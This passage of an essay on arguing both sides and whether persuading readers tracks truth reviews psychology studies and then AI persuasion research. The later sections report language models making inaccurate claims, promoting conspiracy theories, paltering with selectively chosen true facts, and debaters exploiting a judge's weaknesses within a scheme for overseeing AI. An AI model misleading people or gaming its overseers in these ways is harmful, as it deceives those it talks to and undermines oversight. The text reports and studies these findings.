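| Students who compared the candidates on several points at once in the first task | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Average number of references to the city's problems in the script | 2.07 | 1.23 |
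| Average number of references to candidates' proposals in the script | 3.53 | 2.27 |
| Students who made an unsupported claim in the script | 20% | 60% |

One student who had written an essay described a candidate as "reliable, trustworthy, organized", though none of these traits were in the lists. Students who had written a dialogue were more likely to say which proposal would solve which problem and what the other candidate had overlooked.

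Finally, everyone read two historians' conflicting accounts of an imaginary war and explained why they differed. The researchers classed eight of the essay writers and none of the dialogue writers as absolutists, people who treat knowledge as certain fact. Zavala and Kuhn did not test the students beforehand, so they can't be sure that writing the dialogue changed anyone's view of knowledge.

The dialogue may have worked partly because it was more fun, as Zavala and Kuhn acknowledge. Some of the benefit may also have come from more demanding instructions. Students writing a dialogue had to present the best-argued debate they could between two expert, evenly matched commentators, while the others only had to consider the merits of each candidate. And because the researchers supplied both candidates' promises, the exercise shows that writing in two voices helps people use objections that are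 already in front of them, but not that it helps them find new ones.

Thinking harder about one's own view does not seem to have the same effect. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, interviewed people in public places in a large American city who thought that immigrants brought to the country illegally as children should be allowed to stay. Some first watched a video of two actors arguing about illegal immigration, while others watched the same actors give the same ideas in separate speeches. When they explained their own view, 46% of those who saw the argument discussed both letting people stay and sending them back, compared with 29% of those who saw the speeches.

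Two other groups saw no video. In one, people explained their view straight away, and 25% discussed both options. In the other, people first answered questions about whether parents, grandparents and other relatives should also be allowed to stay, and only 4% discussed both options. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that questions about people's own positions can simplify their thinking. The finding is tentative because each group had only about 30 people, and the questions required only yes or no answers. But it suggests that people need to hear an opposing case as well as examine their own.

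### Considering the opposite

Writers can also ask a sceptical question about evidence they have already found. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984), which reports two experiments with 150 people in all. In the first, students with strong views on capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. People usually find the study that supports their side more convincing and become more sure of their view.

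The researchers told some students to be as objective as possible, which made little difference. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, which largely removed the bias. In the second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

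Spamann's law students were just as lopsided when he asked them to be neutral, so a specific task probably helps more than a request for neutrality. A writer can imagine each piece of evidence in a draft pointing the other way. If a survey of 40 people would have seemed too small had it gone against the thesis, it is also too small to support it. This corrects lenient judgement of evidence but not a one-sided search for it, because writers can only do this with evidence they already have.

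Asking for a long list of objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that they could have predicted it. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and learned how it had ended. Some then listed two ways it could have turned out differently, and others listed ten. Those who listed ten thought the real outcome had been more inevitable. The researchers argue that people found ten hard to think of and took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

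Struggling to list ten objections to a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true, because almost anyone would struggle to list ten. Suppose that 95% of people find it hard to think of ten objections to a true claim, and 90% find it hard for a false one. The likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is then only 95/90, or about 1.06, so the difficulty should raise someone's confidence from 50% to about 51%.

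Koriat and colleagues' volunteers listed every reason they could think of for and against their quiz answers, and their confidence became more realistic. Perhaps the exercise didn't backfire because they could stop when they ran out of reasons, or because overconfidence about quiz answers is a different problem from hindsight bias. Perkins's students mostly came up with the best opposing arguments only after he pressed them for more, so it seems better for writers to keep looking than to stop at two or three objections, and to treat running out of ideas as only weak evidence that the claim is true.

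### What an imagined sceptic can't know

Writers could always play Skeptic themselves if the job needed no imagination, and in the simple logic that French studies in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, it needs none. His example has two students, Penelope as Prover and Scott as Skeptic. Penelope claims that if *p* implies *q*, and *q* implies *r*, then *p* implies *r*. Scott grants her the two implications and *p*, and asks how she gets *r*. She says it follows from *q*. He asks why he should grant *q*, and she says it follows from *p*. He asks why he should grant *p*, and she reminds him that he already has. French proves that a rule fixes each of Skeptic's challenges in this game, so Prover can play both parts.

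Objecting to an essay is much harder because the objection often depends on something that isn't in the text, like the question about organising skill that Graham's imagined reader never asked. Writers usually deal with the objections they think of, so an imagined sceptic tends to miss the argument's weakest points. The writer also judges whether each reply is good enough, and is likely to be lenient.

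Suppose a draft has ten mistakes and the writer can notice six of them. Rereading it, however sceptically, will leave the other four. A critic who notices 60% of mistakes, independently of the writer, will find 2.4 of those four on average. A friend with much the same background as the writer might find only one.

Dutilh Novaes (2020) points out in *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice* that real mathematicians play the parts of both prover and sceptic. One of her cases is a failed proof that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, contradicts itself. Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced the proof in 2011, and within days Terence Tao identified a faulty step. Nelson first defended the step, then accepted that he was wrong and wrote, "I withdraw my claim." He was an expert who had worked on the question for years, so he was better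 placed than most people to imagine a sceptic's objections, but he had missed this one.

Critics don't always settle whether an argument is correct, because a request for clarification succeeds only if both sides can agree on what would count as an answer. Another of Dutilh Novaes's cases is a proof of the ABC conjecture that Shinichi Mochizuki posted in 2012. The conjecture is about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Six years later, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said that an essential step in the proof did not work, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it.

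Talking to opponents appears to help school pupils more than talking to allies. Iordanou and Kuhn had 127 young adolescents discuss gas and solar power online to prepare for a class debate. All could consult the same evidence. Pupils in one classroom talked to a series of peers who disagreed with them, and those in another talked only to peers on their own side. The first group used evidence better in their final essays, including essays on a topic they had not discussed. The researchers assigned whole classrooms rather than individual pupils, so other differences between the classes could have contributed.

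Reading an opposing argument can help too. Hart and colleagues had 324 students with firm views on whether gun control works read an article arguing for one side, then explain their own beliefs in an essay. Students whose article contradicted their beliefs were more likely to consider both sides. Some of them had partly changed their minds by then, which probably made considering both sides easier.

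How much a writer gains from talking with opponents may depend on the purpose of the conversation. Schwardmann's debaters listened to the other side for an hour while trying to beat it, and the gap between the two sides' beliefs did not clearly close. In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) had students discuss capital punishment either to persuade each other or to reach a consensus. In their essays, the students who had sought consensus were more likely to mention claims that challenged their own position, to reconcile those claims with it, and to use points their partners had raised.

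### Arguing both sides of human history

Holden Karnofsky combines most of these techniques to form detailed opinions on subjects that are new to him. As he describes in *Learning By Writing*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he reads a little, defends a first guess in writing, lists the weaknesses of his case, reads about the most important one, and revises his claim or switches sides. He repeats this many times before he shows a draft to anyone.

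His example is the claim that life has gradually and consistently got better throughout human history. He began with the relevant parts of two books that defend it, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, and looked for critics who had replied to them. In his first draft, he wrote that the best data cover the last few hundred years and show improvement. He added that hunter-gatherers were very violent, that there is no evidence they lived better, and that they probably fit the same trend. He deliberately stated this more boldly than he could justify, because he wanted a clear target.

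Then he listed the weaknesses. All his charts came from books that might be biased, so he needed to find out whether their authors had left out charts that showed the opposite. The critics' case on violence had looked vague to him, but he had only skimmed it. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good.

The first of these is a worry about filtered evidence, and he could raise it without knowing of any particular missing chart. Karnofsky also marks any claim where he hasn't looked properly at both sides and might change his mind if he did. This partly remedies blind spots, because writers can notice that they haven't looked somewhere even if they can't imagine what they would find.

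By writing early, he also learned what to read. He could have spent months on any of the charts for the last few centuries, but the draft showed that his case for the distant past was much weaker.

He soon reversed his position. In his new draft, he argued that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as relations between men and women and mental health, and that farming ruined this and people have been recovering ever since. He often switches sides like this before he is convinced that his first view is wrong, because he finds that comparing the best case for each side gets him further than trying to be even-handed from the start.

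His search for the strongest evidence for the new claim led him to focus on violence and relations between the sexes. He changed his mind several times about both topics, and he writes of his first two drafts, "I now think both are wrong." In the end, he thought that relations between the sexes before farming had probably been bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive. He also thought that hunter-gatherers had been very violent, but that violence probably got worse after people began farming and fell only later.

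Schwardmann's debaters moved towards a side after spending 15 minutes preparing to argue for it, so Karnofsky's drafts may well have shifted his beliefs too. Arguing for each side in turn could make the shifts partly cancel out, though nobody has tested this on writers, and the side he defended last may have had an advantage. Switching sides also makes him look for evidence for both, which the debaters had no reason to do.

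Karnofsky asks other people for comments only when he can no longer easily find fault with the draft himself, so their effort goes into finding problems he could not. He starts with people he knows who are likely to be interested and helpful, then turns to experts and the public. But by then he has spent a long time on the draft, and Tetlock's work suggests that people who have taken a position become defensive. Karnofsky tries to avoid this by treating publication as a way to find out whether others can see problems, rather than as an announcement that he is right.

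All this is one writer's account of his own habits. He doesn't compare his conclusions with those he would have reached by reading alone, and he can't easily check whether they are true, because few records of early human life survive. He says he ends up agreeing with the experts or the conventional wisdom about half the time, which could mean that the method leads him to the truth or that the extra work was unnecessary. He also finds the method exhausting, and warns that every smaller question he comes across could take a lifetime to answer.

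## Whether persuading other people rewards being right

Writers usually take readers' agreement as a sign that their argument is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same readers would have accepted an argument for a false claim. Suppose a writer persuades 60% of readers when the claim is true and 40% when it is false. One reader's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, which should raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%. If the writer persuades 60% of readers either way, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for the claim.

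Rough estimates of this ratio from several experiments range from below 1, where persuading people is slight evidence against a claim, to more than 5.

### Arguments that count as strong because they persuade

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the Elaboration Likelihood Model. In this model, people who care about a topic and are able to think about it examine the arguments, while others rely more on shortcuts, such as whether the author seems to be an expert. Many experiments found that strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, and that the difference was larger among those who thought carefully. The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe found this reassuring, and concluded in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that the better argument sways people at least sometimes, so writers can argue well and still succeed.

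The difficulty is that Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in test readers who were asked to think about it. O'Keefe himself had pointed out in 1990 that this makes the main finding true by definition, like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If the strong arguments had failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would have concluded that they had chosen the wrong arguments. Areni notes in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that the practice was common.

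Strong arguments could still have been better by some independent standard. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), two judges assessed the 18 arguments Petty and Cacioppo had used for requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The judges asked critical questions about each one, such as whether something else could explain the evidence. About 90% of the answers were favourable for the strong arguments and 71% for the weak ones. So the careful readers in the original experiments had preferred arguments that were better by this standard.

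Readers may have preferred the strong arguments for another reason, though. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) separated how probable a proposal's consequences are from how desirable they are. Their participants judged the consequences in the strong arguments more desirable than those in the weak ones, but no more probable. One strong argument promised graduates higher starting salaries, while a weak one said the exam would make students more anxious. A reader may prefer the first only because they want more money.

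The 2002 study therefore kept the promised benefits the same and changed only the evidence for them. Sixty Dutch students read about a proposed oral exam, and half of them saw poorer evidence. For example, one text said that grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, and the poorer version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The poorer version persuaded students just as well, even those who thought they might have to take the exam. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts that students listed mentioned a weakness in the evidence. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in opinions, but students in a larger sample would probably have noticed the weaknesses just as rarely.

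### The price of arguing well

Writers might fear that they will lose readers if they state a conclusion openly or raise objections. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) checked this against meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments. Each experiment compared two versions of the same text, and a positive correlation means that the version with the listed practice was more persuasive.

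| Practice | Compared with | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion | Leaving it unstated | 17 | 0.10 |
| Stating a specific conclusion | Stating a general one | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of evidence | Not naming them | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | Leaving parts unstated | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raising objections and refuting them | Ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
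| Raising objections without refuting them | Ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 would move a typical reader of the one-sided text from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile, and −0.05 would move them to about the 46th. Results also vary a lot between texts, so refuting an objection will sometimes backfire. But on average the first five practices helped, and O'Keefe concluded that writers don't have to choose between meeting these basic standards and persuading readers.

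The last two rows matter most for correctness. A writer who finds a sound objection and can't answer it should mention it and claim less, but on average mentioning it makes the text slightly less persuasive than leaving it out. A writer who answers it badly may still gain, because readers often can't tell a bad answer from a good one. The experiments compared ways of writing, and people on either side of a question can name their sources and refute objections. So the figures show that a writer who argues well loses little persuasiveness, but not whether arguing well helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong.

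Candour can also make a message less persuasive. O'Keefe (2006), in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy*, gives the example of an operation that patients rate more highly when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The two statements contain the same information, so any difference in persuasiveness comes from the wording. He also discusses evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking, and that those who think it more dangerous are less likely to smoke. A health campaigner who corrected the overestimate would make readers' beliefs more accurate but might also lead more of them to smoke. The campaigner can avoid this without stating anything false by not correcting the mistake.

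### Puzzles that a listener can check

People who have the right answer persuade others much more reliably when the problem is one of logic. In one well-known problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to know, because they haven't been told whether Linda is married.

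Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their answers to problems of this kind. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. This was true of ten-year-olds as well as adults, and many participants later solved new problems of the same type alone.

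Groups can also do far better than individuals on Wason's selection task. In the usual version, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone and 75% of groups of five or six got it right.

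Mercier's theory that reasoning evolved for argument predicts results like these, but they are also partly due to the problems themselves. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied group problem-solving, argued that an answer is demonstrable only if the group agrees on the rules for judging answers and has enough information, and members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone explains it. Anyone who hears the two cases about Linda can check them immediately, without trusting the speaker.

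Political and moral questions usually fail one of these conditions. Two neighbours might agree on what it would cost to open the library on Mondays and still disagree about whether it is worth the money, because they have no shared rule for weighing it against road repairs. On why unions declined, people may agree on what would count as evidence but be unable to check most of it during the discussion. A listener who can't check has to go by how convincing the argument sounds, which is a weaker guide to whether it is right, even when the argument is about logic. When Trouche and colleagues presented participants' own explanations to them as someone else's, those who didn't notice accepted right ones only about 1.7 times as often as wrong ones.

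### The number of facts

Researchers can now test this on real political issues with language models, because they can assign a model any side, change its instructions, and count the claims it makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

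The most effective of eight instructions was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With it, the model moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Asking the model to appeal to the other person's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

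The researchers then used a model with web access to rate 466,769 of these claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that a second model expected to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
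| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to invent information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. This is probably because people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce a lot of it quickly. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in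 an average conversation.

The study can't show whether people ended up with better opinions, because a political position isn't true or false in the way a claim about hospital waiting times is. It does show that they didn't penalise inaccuracy, which is understandable, since someone chatting for nine minutes can't look up 22 claims. Human essayists produce facts more slowly, but their readers also struggle to check a long list of them.

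### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Before 2025, the best-known experiments of this kind showed that talking to a language model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. This left open whether the models succeeded because they were right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

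The table shows how far participants' belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved in the direction the model was arguing.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
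| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the differences between the sides are small enough to be chance. For those models, persuading someone had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Participants in the first experiment also thought the arguments for the conspiracy theories were slightly stronger than those against them (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and contained more that was new to them, perhaps because invented evidence is bound to be new. They had also chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued for one was supporting part of what they already thought.

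The largest changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, so a shift that large has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. One reason may be that some participants heard a decisive objection to a theory, while false theories rarely have decisive arguments in their favour.

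Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, its arguments kept 64% of their usual effect, although few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true but selectively chosen evidence.

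Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories that the researchers told it to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a persuader's refusal to mislead can move listeners toward the truth even when they can't check anything. But readers benefit from this only if they know which persuaders refuse.

### Two advocates in front of a judge

In all these conversations, participants heard from only one side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two systems argue opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In early tests, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In that setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that making the debaters more persuasive made judges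 more accurate. Without a hidden text, debate did not reliably make judges more accurate than answering alone.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, including one about cloth masks. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

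Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser. The next table shows how often judges changed their answers, depending on whether they started out right and how confident they were.

| Starting confidence | Single adviser: wrong to right | Single adviser: right to wrong | Debate: wrong to right | Debate: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
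| Low (up to 40%) | 54% | 41% | 62% | 12% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 47% | 36% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong (over 70%) | 42% | 27% | 33% | 13% |

Dividing each "wrong to right" figure by the matching "right to wrong" figure gives the likelihood ratio of a change of mind. The ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6 for a single adviser. For debate, it is about 2.5 among the more confident judges and 5 among the least confident. Most of the improvement with debate came from judges who were right and stayed right. Debates corrected mistaken judges about as often as a single adviser did, and less often among the most confident, though that difference could be chance. Hearing the other side therefore seems mainly to protect judges from bad arguments.

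Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after a debate. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges who heard one adviser did worse than if they had always given even odds.

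Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Their 507 participants had no special knowledge of these subjects, and about half started with a false belief about the subject they were given. On questions with two possible answers, debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Participants were still wrong over 40% of the time after a debate, but those who then said they were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

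Some of these judges then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so discussion didn't improve it. Unlike the groups working on logic puzzles, who could work out who was right from the problem itself, these groups had only their memories of the same short debate. Voting without discussion worked better. Majority answers were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, these figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

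Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges, giving some a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When the panel was seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. A switch was therefore evidence against the new answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. When the seven judges came from different models with different backgrounds, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so a switch was evidence for the new answer, with a ratio of 2.5. Identical judges probably find the same bad arguments convincing, and friends who share an author's background may too.

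Debate did not reliably help AI judges working alone either. When the judges had no assigned belief, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this even as the training improved accuracy on mathematical problems.

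### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is most informative when readers can check the argument for themselves, have heard the other side, and the writer would be worse off for misleading them. The model that argued for conspiracy theories faced no penalty during the conversation, and in the first experiment participants trusted AI more afterwards. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points and ended 6 points below where it had started. For ethical reasons everyone in this group got the correction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of learning about the deception. But a persuader who expected readers to see such a correction would have done better to say nothing. Similarly, sellers in the disclosure game reveal their weak points because buyers penalize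 them for staying silent.

People seem to consider this risk when they speak in public. In the last experiment, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. Hearing the case for it raised the share who would publish a supporting post by at most 9 points, depending on the model, although the two cases had changed private beliefs by about the same amount. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they might have to answer for. Nobody actually published a post, so these figures reflect only what people said they would do.

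If this holds for other subjects, an author learns more from readers who first doubted a claim but are now willing to repeat it under their own names than from readers who say it convinced them. An essay can become popular because people who already agreed with it passed it on, and they would have approved of it about as much if it had been wrong. Graham's fear that pleasing readers will corrupt a writer's ideas applies mainly to readers who already agree. It is hard to please readers with a false claim if they know the subject and the case against the claim, and will say so publicly if it fails.
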